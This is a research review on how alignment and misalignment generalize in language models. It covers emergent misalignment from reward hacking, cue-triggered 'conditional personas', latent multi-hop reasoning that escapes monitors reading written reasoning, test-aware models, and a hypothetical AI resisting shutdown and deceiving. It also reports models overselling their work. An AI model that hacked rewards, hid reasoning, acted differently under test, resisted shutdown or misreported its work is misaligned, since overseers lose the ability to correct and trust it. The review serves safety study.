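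Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hinted at ways to cheat. Only copies that learned to hack became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting kept their misalignment at about the level of non-hackers. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe another replication, from the UK AI Security Institute. Their models also learned to hack, but misalignment was low on all but one of the tests. In a discussion of the results, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to tell whether inoculation had worked. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage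 of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Reward hacking can therefore spread to other misconduct, but how far varies a lot between models and training set-ups.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after RL it was more misaligned than reward-hacking models that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was a poor guide to what else it would learn alongside the hacking.

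### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Akshay Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, avoiding unnecessary risk and accepting correction, and 12 domains, such as health, law, engineering and creative writing. A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one domain. For example, truthfulness in health might mean correcting an unsupported medical claim, and truthfulness in science might mean separating measured results from assumed ones. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward.

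These conversations made up 5% of the RL training, and ordinary RL data made up the other 95%. The researchers compared the result with a baseline trained from the same starting model with the same amount of computing power, but only on ordinary RL data.

The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built for this purpose, including tests of deception, reward hacking and medical advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the large number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. On the 16 tests that used data from real users, the average gain was 3.6 points. The significance calculations account for variation between test answers, but not for how much the scores would change if OpenAI repeated the training. Repeating the training made a considerable difference in Jose and Stastny's runs.

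The reward mattered more than the topics of the conversations. The model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests, while another model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any.

### Good conduct learned only in health

The strongest evidence that good conduct spread between domains comes from a run in which all the special conversations were about health. The other 95% of the training data was identical to the baseline's. This model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. The table shows four of the tests, scored so that 1 is best.

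| Test | Baseline | Health-only model | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

The first result is the most striking because medical conversations have nothing to do with software tests. But it depends on how one measures reward hacking. The model trained on all 12 domains made a similar gain on the same reward hacking test, yet on another test, which uses impossible coding tasks, it misbehaved 47.3% of the time, only slightly less than the baseline (49.7%). In the opposite experiment, a model trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

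Some of the better scores came from refusing more often. The model trained on all domains refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment tests, versus 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, versus 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases that neither model had refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. But in that comparison the gains almost disappeared on two tests that matter for alignment: the score for avoiding deception in reasoning fell by 0.003, and the score for avoiding scheming rose by 0.002.

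The paper also reports that the model trained on all domains gained a significant 4.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a significant 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Its gains in competition mathematics and instruction following were not significant. Training for good conduct therefore did not make the model less capable, but many safety tests partly measure capability, so some of the safety gain may be a gain in capability.

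The better conduct also partly persisted when researchers tried to undo it. A prompt that told the model to give bad medical guidance lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. The trained model also lost less of its good conduct when the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, but they compared it with a model from before RL, so ordinary RL could explain the difference. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no such protection from adding extra text about aligned AI to pretraining, and those models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

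*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) also found that narrow training can improve conduct more widely. Training a model on examples based on written ethical principles made it safer even in categories of harm that the researchers had left out of the training.

### A trait in a new domain or a different character

The health-only result looks like compositional generalization. The model could already write code, and after training on good conduct in medical conversations, it cheated less at coding. On this reading, the model combined two familiar parts, good conduct and coding, in a new way.

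Jagadeesh and colleagues favour another explanation, that the training changed the model's overall persona. They draw on Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Examples of the assistant hiding flaws in a customer's code fit a malicious character better than a helpful one, and a malicious character also gives bad medical advice. This explains why the same code did less harm when the user had asked for it, and why inoculation prompting can work. In both cases, the model learns the same behaviour, but the behaviour suggests a different character because it was requested.

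Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, and compared the features before and after training on bad advice. One feature was especially active in text about toxic characters. Adding it to the original model's activity caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Some reasoning models trained on wrong answers also produced text about having a "bad boy" persona. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in four open models. It traces these features to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

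An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one trait in one domain and testing the other combinations. Suppose a model trains only on honest medical advice. The explanations then predict different results:

| Test | Narrow habit | Trait combined with a new domain | Change of persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty in medicine | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Honesty in law | No change | Improves | Improves |
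| Fairness in medicine | No change | No change | Improves |
| Fairness in law | No change | No change | Improves |

The health-only run is inconclusive because it did not isolate one trait. If the run rewarded honesty as well as other good conduct in its medical conversations, honesty alone could have carried over to coding. Betley and colleagues' result is closer to the last row, because hiding a security flaw and praising Nazis have little in common except that the same kind of malicious character might do both.

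Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. If one persona controlled all good conduct, models that did well on one test should have done well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models identically. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, somewhat more than chance would produce. These results suggest only a weak shared tendency.

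### Where the misconduct spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misconduct is concentrated near the training data, whereas a complete change of character should also affect every kind of conversation. The more similar the original model's internal activity was for a test question and for the training examples, the worse the model's answers became after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance, meaning how much this activity differed, and misconduct averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, so the forecast would be less accurate for single questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise report that activity recorded before fine-tuning can predict where misalignment appears afterwards.

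Li and colleagues then prompted ordinary models to play an evil character and found that, on average, the models' misconduct had almost no relation to distance from the training data. They take this as evidence against the persona explanation. But the relationship varied widely among the four models, and in one it was as strong with prompting as after fine-tuning.

A study by Li and colleagues gives a better argument against a single evil persona. They identified a direction of misalignment in the internal activity of a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. The copy's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. The two kinds of training had apparently produced different internal changes, although both made the model misbehave broadly.

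Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, came closest to testing the compositional explanation. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticizing and summarizing). They fine-tuned each model on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12. Misconduct spread easily to other domains when the task stayed the same, but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too. Part of the difference may be that a summary leaves less room for harmful suggestions than advice does.

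Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small network trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two kinds of answer, one of which they labelled misaligned. The better the network had learned a task, the further misaligned answers spread to other domains. They suggest that a network handles a well-learned task with the same internal computation in every domain, so a change in one domain affects all of them. If this also holds for large models, better compositional generalization would spread bad conduct further, and presumably good conduct as well. The evidence so far is a correlation across only six tasks.

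The artificial experiment still does not show that misconduct spreads to new combinations. The researchers varied the share of misaligned answers in the network's initial training but never went below 32.5%, so that training probably included such answers in every domain. Raising the share to 100% roughly doubled the spread on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. Fine-tuning may therefore have revived conduct that the network had already learned, which is closer to selecting a persona than to combining parts. The same problem applies to commercial models, because their earlier training already included good and bad conduct in most domains. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, still calls the reason for such broad generalization an open question.

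### Misconduct that appears only with a cue

The two explanations may both be partly right, because a model can learn a persona and also learn when to use it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, one fifth of which were for fish dishes that all contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including "How do I make a quick buck?" But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

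The model had connected fish with harmful conduct and applied the connection to questions that were not about recipes. This fits the compositional explanation. But the harm also went beyond poisoned food, which fits the persona explanation. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and suggest that models can learn "conditional personas".

The usual remedies can hide such a persona. In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When told to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, and the rate with the same instruction was 0.41%.

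Inoculation prompting can itself create a cue that triggers unwanted behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it when the question used the same answer format as the training examples. Many also did so under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The familiar words triggered the behavior even though "never" reversed their meaning, an error much like the ones SCAN was built to detect. Anthropic's models may be less prone to this because they learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing. Both conditions reduced conditional misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' smaller experiments, but neither reliably eliminated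 it.

Better compositional generalization could therefore reduce misbehavior or increase it, though no experiment has tested either effect. A model might stop misbehaving under the opposite instruction if it interpreted "never" correctly. But it might also recognize a familiar cue in more combinations and misbehave in more of them. Its developers could still miss the problem, because they would have to guess the cue before they could test for it.

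## Facts learned separately and combined inside the model

Language models can also combine facts, sometimes without writing anything down. Suppose one training document says that John Lennon performed "Imagine", and another says that he married Yoko Ono. To name the spouse of the song's performer, the model has to recall the performer and then his spouse, which takes two steps, or hops. This is much easier if the model is allowed to write down the first step. Answering immediately requires latent reasoning, or reasoning inside the network without written intermediate steps.

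When a model internally combines facts it learned separately, each fact is familiar and only the combination is new, so this is a form of compositional generalization. It matters for alignment because a model might work out dangerous facts that developers removed from the training data, using what remains. People also check how models reach decisions by reading their written reasoning, which shows less of the process if more of the steps happen inside the network.

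### Why earlier models failed

A correct answer about "Imagine" proves little, because many web pages mention both the song and Yoko Ono, and a model could simply associate the two. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

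Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the marriages and birthplaces of 693 fictional couples. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions about where the first person's spouse was born, with answers given both with and without the middle step. For the other 243, the researchers trained the models only on the separate facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test.

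The models learned the single facts and generally did well on the test when they could write out the middle step. When they could not, all four did no better than chance.

The order in which a network stores facts does not seem to fully explain the failure. A network processes a question through a series of layers, so it can use the second fact only if that fact is stored in a later layer than the first. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the model would not fail completely. The researchers also trained different layers on each kind of fact to force the right order, and the model still failed. They suspect that the network represents Hay in one form when Hay is an answer and needs a different form to look up facts about Hay.

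The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when only one fact was new. In that experiment, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked it who created that language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could recall only about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so even if it had combined the facts perfectly, it would have scored about 65%. The paper's first version was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, but the 2025 revision concludes that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning.

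Small models trained from scratch show a similar limit. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also included sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best mix of such sentences, a model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who were not in the later fine-tuning data. For people who never appeared in a combined sentence, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2%, even when the model recalled 97% of the single facts.

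Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts, much like the SCAN networks that failed on "jump twice".

Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them three people's birth years, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". None reliably beat guessing when they had to give Bob's birth year without writing out the steps. The largest Transformers reached about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

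### What recent models can do

Commercial models have improved a lot since then. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on chains of real facts that are unlikely to appear together. For example, they had to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%.

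| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend partly on Greenblatt appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to each question, which gave the models more computation but nowhere to write their reasoning. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score from 18% to 34%. Gemini's written reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Gemini's scores could still be too high if some reasoning went unreported, but the chance of this is small.

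Recalling several facts at once is easier for models than using one fact to find the next. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to recall and add two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, it was right 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% on the first task and 36.0% on the second.

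These results need not contradict those of Karmim and colleagues, because famous people and chemical elements appear in many combinations in ordinary text, even if a particular pair never appears together.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times without written reasoning. In four of the questions, the last three steps are to find the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each row of the table adds a step at the beginning.

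| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Names it as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| Calls it the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Also replaces "the Danube" with the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Also replaces "Ulm" with Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and Astra may sometimes reach an answer without taking every step.

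The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition problem that takes a human 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included similar problems.

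Subramani had suspected the same thing but dropped that explanation after Astra answered newly invented questions. But Astra also missed questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. The 30.9-minute figure therefore applies to competition mathematics, not to reasoning in general.

It is unclear why Astra improved so much. One possible explanation is that it is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once. A fact stored in an early layer would then be available again on the next pass, so the order in which the layers store facts would matter less. Subramani finds this explanation more likely after the test, but Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* treats the reports about Astra's design as rumours.

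### Inferring a fact that no document states

In two-hop tests, the training data or the prompt states each fact separately. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can also work out a fact that is never stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One example might state that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so no single example identified City 50337, but together the examples showed that it was Paris.

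The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was. Across ten fine-tuned copies and five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time without written reasoning. It also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

The food question requires the model to combine the city's identity, which it learned in fine-tuning, with what people eat in France, which it already knew from pretraining. Only one of the two facts was new, as in the programming-language experiment, so this result need not conflict with the failure on invented couples. Treutlein and colleagues think the model probably identified the city during training rather than when they asked. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when they put up to 200 of the distance examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them.

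Results on the other four tasks were mixed. Models could often write the definition of a simple function such as x + 14 from examples of its inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complicated functions. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave more probability to 80% than models trained on a 70% coin did. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many examples. When the examples came from two unnamed functions, models did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than the baseline.

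GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They repeated one task, working out hidden values of 0 or 1 from sums, with Llama 3 and got similar results. This extends the finding to another model family but does not replicate the city result. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later grouped these inferences with a finding it attributes to Betley and colleagues, that fine-tuned models can describe the behaviour they have learned.

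### Removing dangerous material from training data

A model that can infer that an unnamed city is Paris from its distances to other cities might also infer a dangerous laboratory method from harmless descriptions of standard methods. In that case, removing every document that states the dangerous method would not be enough to keep the model from learning it.

Treutlein and colleagues considered this unlikely for the models of 2024, because it would require much more complex inferences. Their model's task was also unusually easy, because it saw about 5,000 examples per city, all in a similar form, whereas hints in real training data are scattered among irrelevant documents. But they note that real data is more varied, which might help.

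In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this more directly in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The models knew much less about biological threats, with no observed loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Models of this size therefore could not reconstruct most of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. But they could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example after a web search.

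This is good evidence that filtering works on small models, but weaker evidence about the largest ones, since GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring unstated facts and Astra can follow longer chains than its predecessor. A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can also derive a missing fact when asked, even if it did not infer the fact in training. Filtering is therefore likely to work best for knowledge that takes new experiments to rediscover, and worst for conclusions that follow from public facts in a few steps.

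### What written reasoning still shows

When models failed at even two hops, there was reason to hope that they would have to write out any complicated plan. Balesni and colleagues considered this possibility but warned against relying on it, because their results changed so much with the set-up. The hope is weakened further by OpenAI's report that Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, a second model that read only the written reasoning generally judged Astra's behaviour less accurately than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out relevant evidence. Most of the gap closed when the reasoning was longer.

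Hard tasks still seem to need written steps. OpenAI collected mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve (the upper end is dozens of pages). Astra's accuracy fell to 20% on the longest chain in the table above, although each step was simple. A long investigation or software project involves far more steps that depend on one another, so much of the reasoning behind it should still appear in writing.

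However, trivia questions may understate what a model can do inside the network during real work. An agent often has the relevant facts in a file or an e-mail and does not need to recall them. When Greenblatt supplied tables with all the facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Those questions required only matching entries between tables, so they are the easiest case.

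A harness leaves a record in text and code, but a model that combines facts inside the network leaves no written record. Most of the improvement in this skill seems to have come with new commercial models, so it would probably have happened without research aimed at two-hop questions. Allen-Zhu's advice to teach reasoning earlier in pretraining could still speed up further improvement.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much unseen reasoning a model's design allows. It builds on a Google DeepMind measure, the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can read, such as written reasoning. Redwood Research wants AI companies to share such information. The measure indicates how much hidden reasoning a design allows, but not how well a model uses that capacity. Subramani reports that Astra's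 depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's, although Astra can combine far more facts without writing anything down.

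## Treating alignment as a generalization problem

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, its developers have to rely more on testing its behavior, and they can test only a tiny share of the situations it will face. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat this as a problem in learning theory. They divide the developers' intention into many separate requirements, train a model on some of them and ask how well it will meet the rest. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, takes its name from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when success on a sample of examples carries over to new examples of the same kind.

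### One score or many requirements

The main example is a self-driving car. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so developers may train the car's network to imitate human drivers instead. The network then learns the drivers' bad habits, such as rolling slowly through stop signs. Imitation also gives rare dangers very little weight.

Rare hazards can add very little to a driving network's average loss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what the human driver did. When a human swerves to avoid an obstacle, model A gives equal probability to swerving and to hitting it, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If such hazards come up once in 10,000 situations, they add only about 0.00007 to model A's average loss. Model B always swerves, but it predicts slightly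 less accurately where people drive on a wide, empty road, which adds 0.0001 to its average. Model A therefore has the lower average loss and counts as the better driver by this measure.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single score with a population of requirements, T. Each requirement has its own loss, its own distribution of situations and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. One might measure imitation in ordinary traffic, and another might measure collisions in hazardous situations. If r(h) is model h's average loss on a requirement, the model violates that requirement when r(h) > τ. The quantity to minimize is the probability of violating a requirement picked at random from T:

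P(r(h) > τ)

Once the model meets a threshold, it gets no credit for improving further on that measure, so it cannot make up for collisions by driving more like a human on empty roads. Developers can also weight hazards as heavily as they like, however rare those hazards are on real roads.

They can then hold some requirements back from training. A model that relies on a trick to score well on the training requirements will often fail the others. If the delivery robot had trained only on streets where the right house had a red door, a held-back requirement with doors of other colours would have exposed the problem.

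### The cost of measuring the gap

Developers need to know how much worse a model does on the whole population of requirements than on those it trained on. To measure this gap, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by its squared violation, which is (r(h) − τ)² if the model's r(h) exceeds the threshold τ and zero otherwise. They then subtract the average score over the training requirements from the average over the population.

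Theorem 1 gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate this gap to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that the estimate is further off. All losses and thresholds must lie between 0 and 1. The developers sample N fresh requirements, and also pick N times from the training requirements, with repeats allowed. They test the model on k new examples each time, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

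For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, 8 × 4.382 / 0.01 is about 3,505.6, so N = 3,506. With k = 10, the total is 2Nk = 70,120 examples.

Even with this much testing, the estimate is rough. A model that exceeded the threshold of every unseen requirement by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of only 0.09, so the estimate could be zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples, a thousand times as many examples as before. The paper also describes a method that uses fewer examples. The number it needs grows a hundredfold for the same reduction in error, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

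A simple pass/fail check, in which developers accept the model only if it passes every requirement they sample, needs far fewer examples. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples for each, or 2,100 examples in all, the paper's Theorem 4 guarantees that a model that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. Lowering the 10% threshold to 1% takes 600 requirements.

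Even then, the check can miss a rare but serious violation. If a model violates one in 1,000 requirements, a sample of 600 will include none of the violated ones about 55% of the time. Developers can give the most important requirements more weight in the population, but only those they have thought of.

### From training requirements to unseen ones

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a way to train a model that meets all its training requirements. After each round of training, they increase the weight of the requirements that the latest model did worst on, then train again. The final system picks at random among the models from all the rounds. The adversary used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly steered training towards the maze levels where the agent fell furthest short.

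The guarantee for this method depends on two strong assumptions. A single model must be able to meet every requirement by some margin, and training must find a nearly optimal model for any set of weights. The number of rounds can also be very large. With 100 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, the bound requires training a model in each of 24,355 rounds, though fewer might be enough in practice.

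More importantly, the guarantee covers only the requirements the model was trained on. The paper provides a way to measure whether alignment has generalized to unseen requirements, but it does not establish how many requirements a model must train on before that happens.

Compositional generalization might be part of the explanation, although the paper does not discuss it. For example, OpenAI's training covered 15 traits in 12 domains. If each pair, such as honesty in medicine, is one requirement, there are 180 requirements but only 27 parts (the traits and the domains). A model that learned the parts separately might meet all 180 requirements after training on a few dozen, while one that treated every pair as a special case would need training on all of them. The gap estimate could help tell these models apart, because it applies to any finished model, however it was trained.

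### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees apply only to the chosen population of requirements. If that population leaves out something people care about, a model can pass every test and still behave badly. Even a long list of requirements may cover too little, because many entries may be near-duplicates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and search for missing ones, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test.

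The developers must also sample the requirements independently and choose the model before they evaluate it. If they test five versions and release the one with the best result, they need a new sample to support the guarantee, because that result may have been due to luck.

A model that recognizes tests is a more serious problem. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise, it could pass all 70,120 examples, and the estimate would be accurate for tests but useless for predicting its behaviour in real use. More examples of the same kind would not help. The developers would need test situations that the model cannot tell from real ones, perhaps taken from real use.

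### A vase on the worktop

Benjamin Plaut, one of the researchers who gave the CoinRun agent a mentor, regards such deception as a failure of generalization too. He defines alignment by behaviour, so an agent is aligned in a situation if it acts as intended there, and the remaining question is whether that behaviour carries over to other situations. On this view, the loss of supervision is a change of situation like any other, and a deceptive agent's good behaviour fails to carry over when supervision ends.

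Researchers can test this definition without first finding an agent's true goal, which they cannot observe and which may not exist. But behaviour in tested situations is weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere if nobody knows what produced it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a model must behave well for the right reasons before anyone can be confident about its behaviour in situations they cannot check. Plaut accepts that goals still matter, because an agent that tries to be safe and fails differs from one that does not try. He also notes that his approach leaves out some harms, such as those that arise from interactions between agents that are each safe alone.

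Even perfect generalization can't supply information that the training data lack, as Plaut shows with a robot that learns to make coffee. During training, the worktop holds only mugs and ingredients, but in someone's kitchen it also holds a vase. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or unimportant, and the training data fit all three possibilities.

Adding vases to the training data would fix this case, but not the next one with an unfamiliar object. An agent may even encounter things that did not exist when it was trained.

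Compositional generalization would help only if the robot had learned about vases somewhere else. A robot that had learned to protect fragile belongings while cleaning could apply the same rule while making coffee. Language models are trained on a lot of text about vases, so they are more likely to lack information about the owner, such as whether the owner was about to throw this vase away.

Plaut therefore wants agents to be cautious when they are uncertain, either by asking for help, as in CoinRun, or by stopping. He and his colleagues tested stopping by prompting language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they could not rule out harmful consequences. Safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. A misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty, so Plaut sees caution as part of training an aligned agent rather than as a way to catch a misaligned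 one.

### Why skill might reach further

In the vase example, values can fail to carry over for lack of information. Nate Soares expects a worse failure, in which values that seemed secure break down as the AI becomes more capable. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from the game and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works at first, but once the AI's skills start to reach far beyond it, the AI resists shutdown and deceives people when that is useful.

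In this story, because shutdown would stop the AI from achieving most goals, greater skill tends to weaken its acceptance of shutdown but not its habits of accurate thinking.

Soares wrote in 2022 that correct answers to moral questions would not reassure him, since they show what an AI knows and not what it wants. He conceded that this makes his view hard to refute before it is too late, but said he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sudden collapse in alignment. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and no such collapse is evident. That is some evidence against a sudden collapse, though not against values that drift slowly.

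In the August 2026 post with the logarithm example, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq makes a related argument that doesn't depend on a sudden break. Reality corrects errors of skill but not errors of value. For instance, adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers but can hurt a student's performance on a mathematics test. Students notice this and try to stay calm because they want to do well. People mostly feel no such need to make up for the births that contraception prevents, because reproduction was evolution's "goal" and not theirs.

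An AI might correct its values if it wanted the values its trainers intended. But as Bushnaq replies, the trainers would first have to instil that desire strongly enough to outweigh the AI's other desires.

His other argument is that training may reward the wrong conduct from the start. An AI with human-like empathy might spend part of its training wondering whether solving mathematics problems is the best use of its time. An AI that cared only about the problems would score slightly better, so training would favour it. Human raters may likewise reward agreeable answers over sincere ones. Skill is less vulnerable to such mistakes. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records but supplied Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model would still learn something useful.

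If Bushnaq is right about this, better generalization will not solve the problem. A model that learned to please its raters and generalized perfectly would please people in every new situation. Testing it on held-back requirements would not reveal the fault either if the same raters judged the results.

When OpenAI rewarded good conduct in health conversations, the model also cheated less on one set of coding tests, so imperfect rewards can still teach good conduct that carries over to other tasks. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This fits Bushnaq's account, because those tasks are the hardest for people to grade.

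One reader who replied to an early draft of Bushnaq's argument accepted that AI systems converge on skills but not on goals, but pointed out that language models probably learn a decent picture of human values just by modelling the world. They lack a reliable connection between that picture and their actions. This connection would be easier to teach to a model that learned from fewer examples, because the trainers could check each example more carefully. Compositional generalization could provide this advantage, since a few examples would then cover many combinations.

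### Why alignment might reach further

Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same observation. Millidge argues that people discuss their values constantly, so a model can learn them from ordinary text with almost no extra effort, while acting effectively over long periods in a complicated world is much harder to learn. Millidge adds that people seldom get into trouble by mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. More often, they do not know what they want or cannot achieve it.

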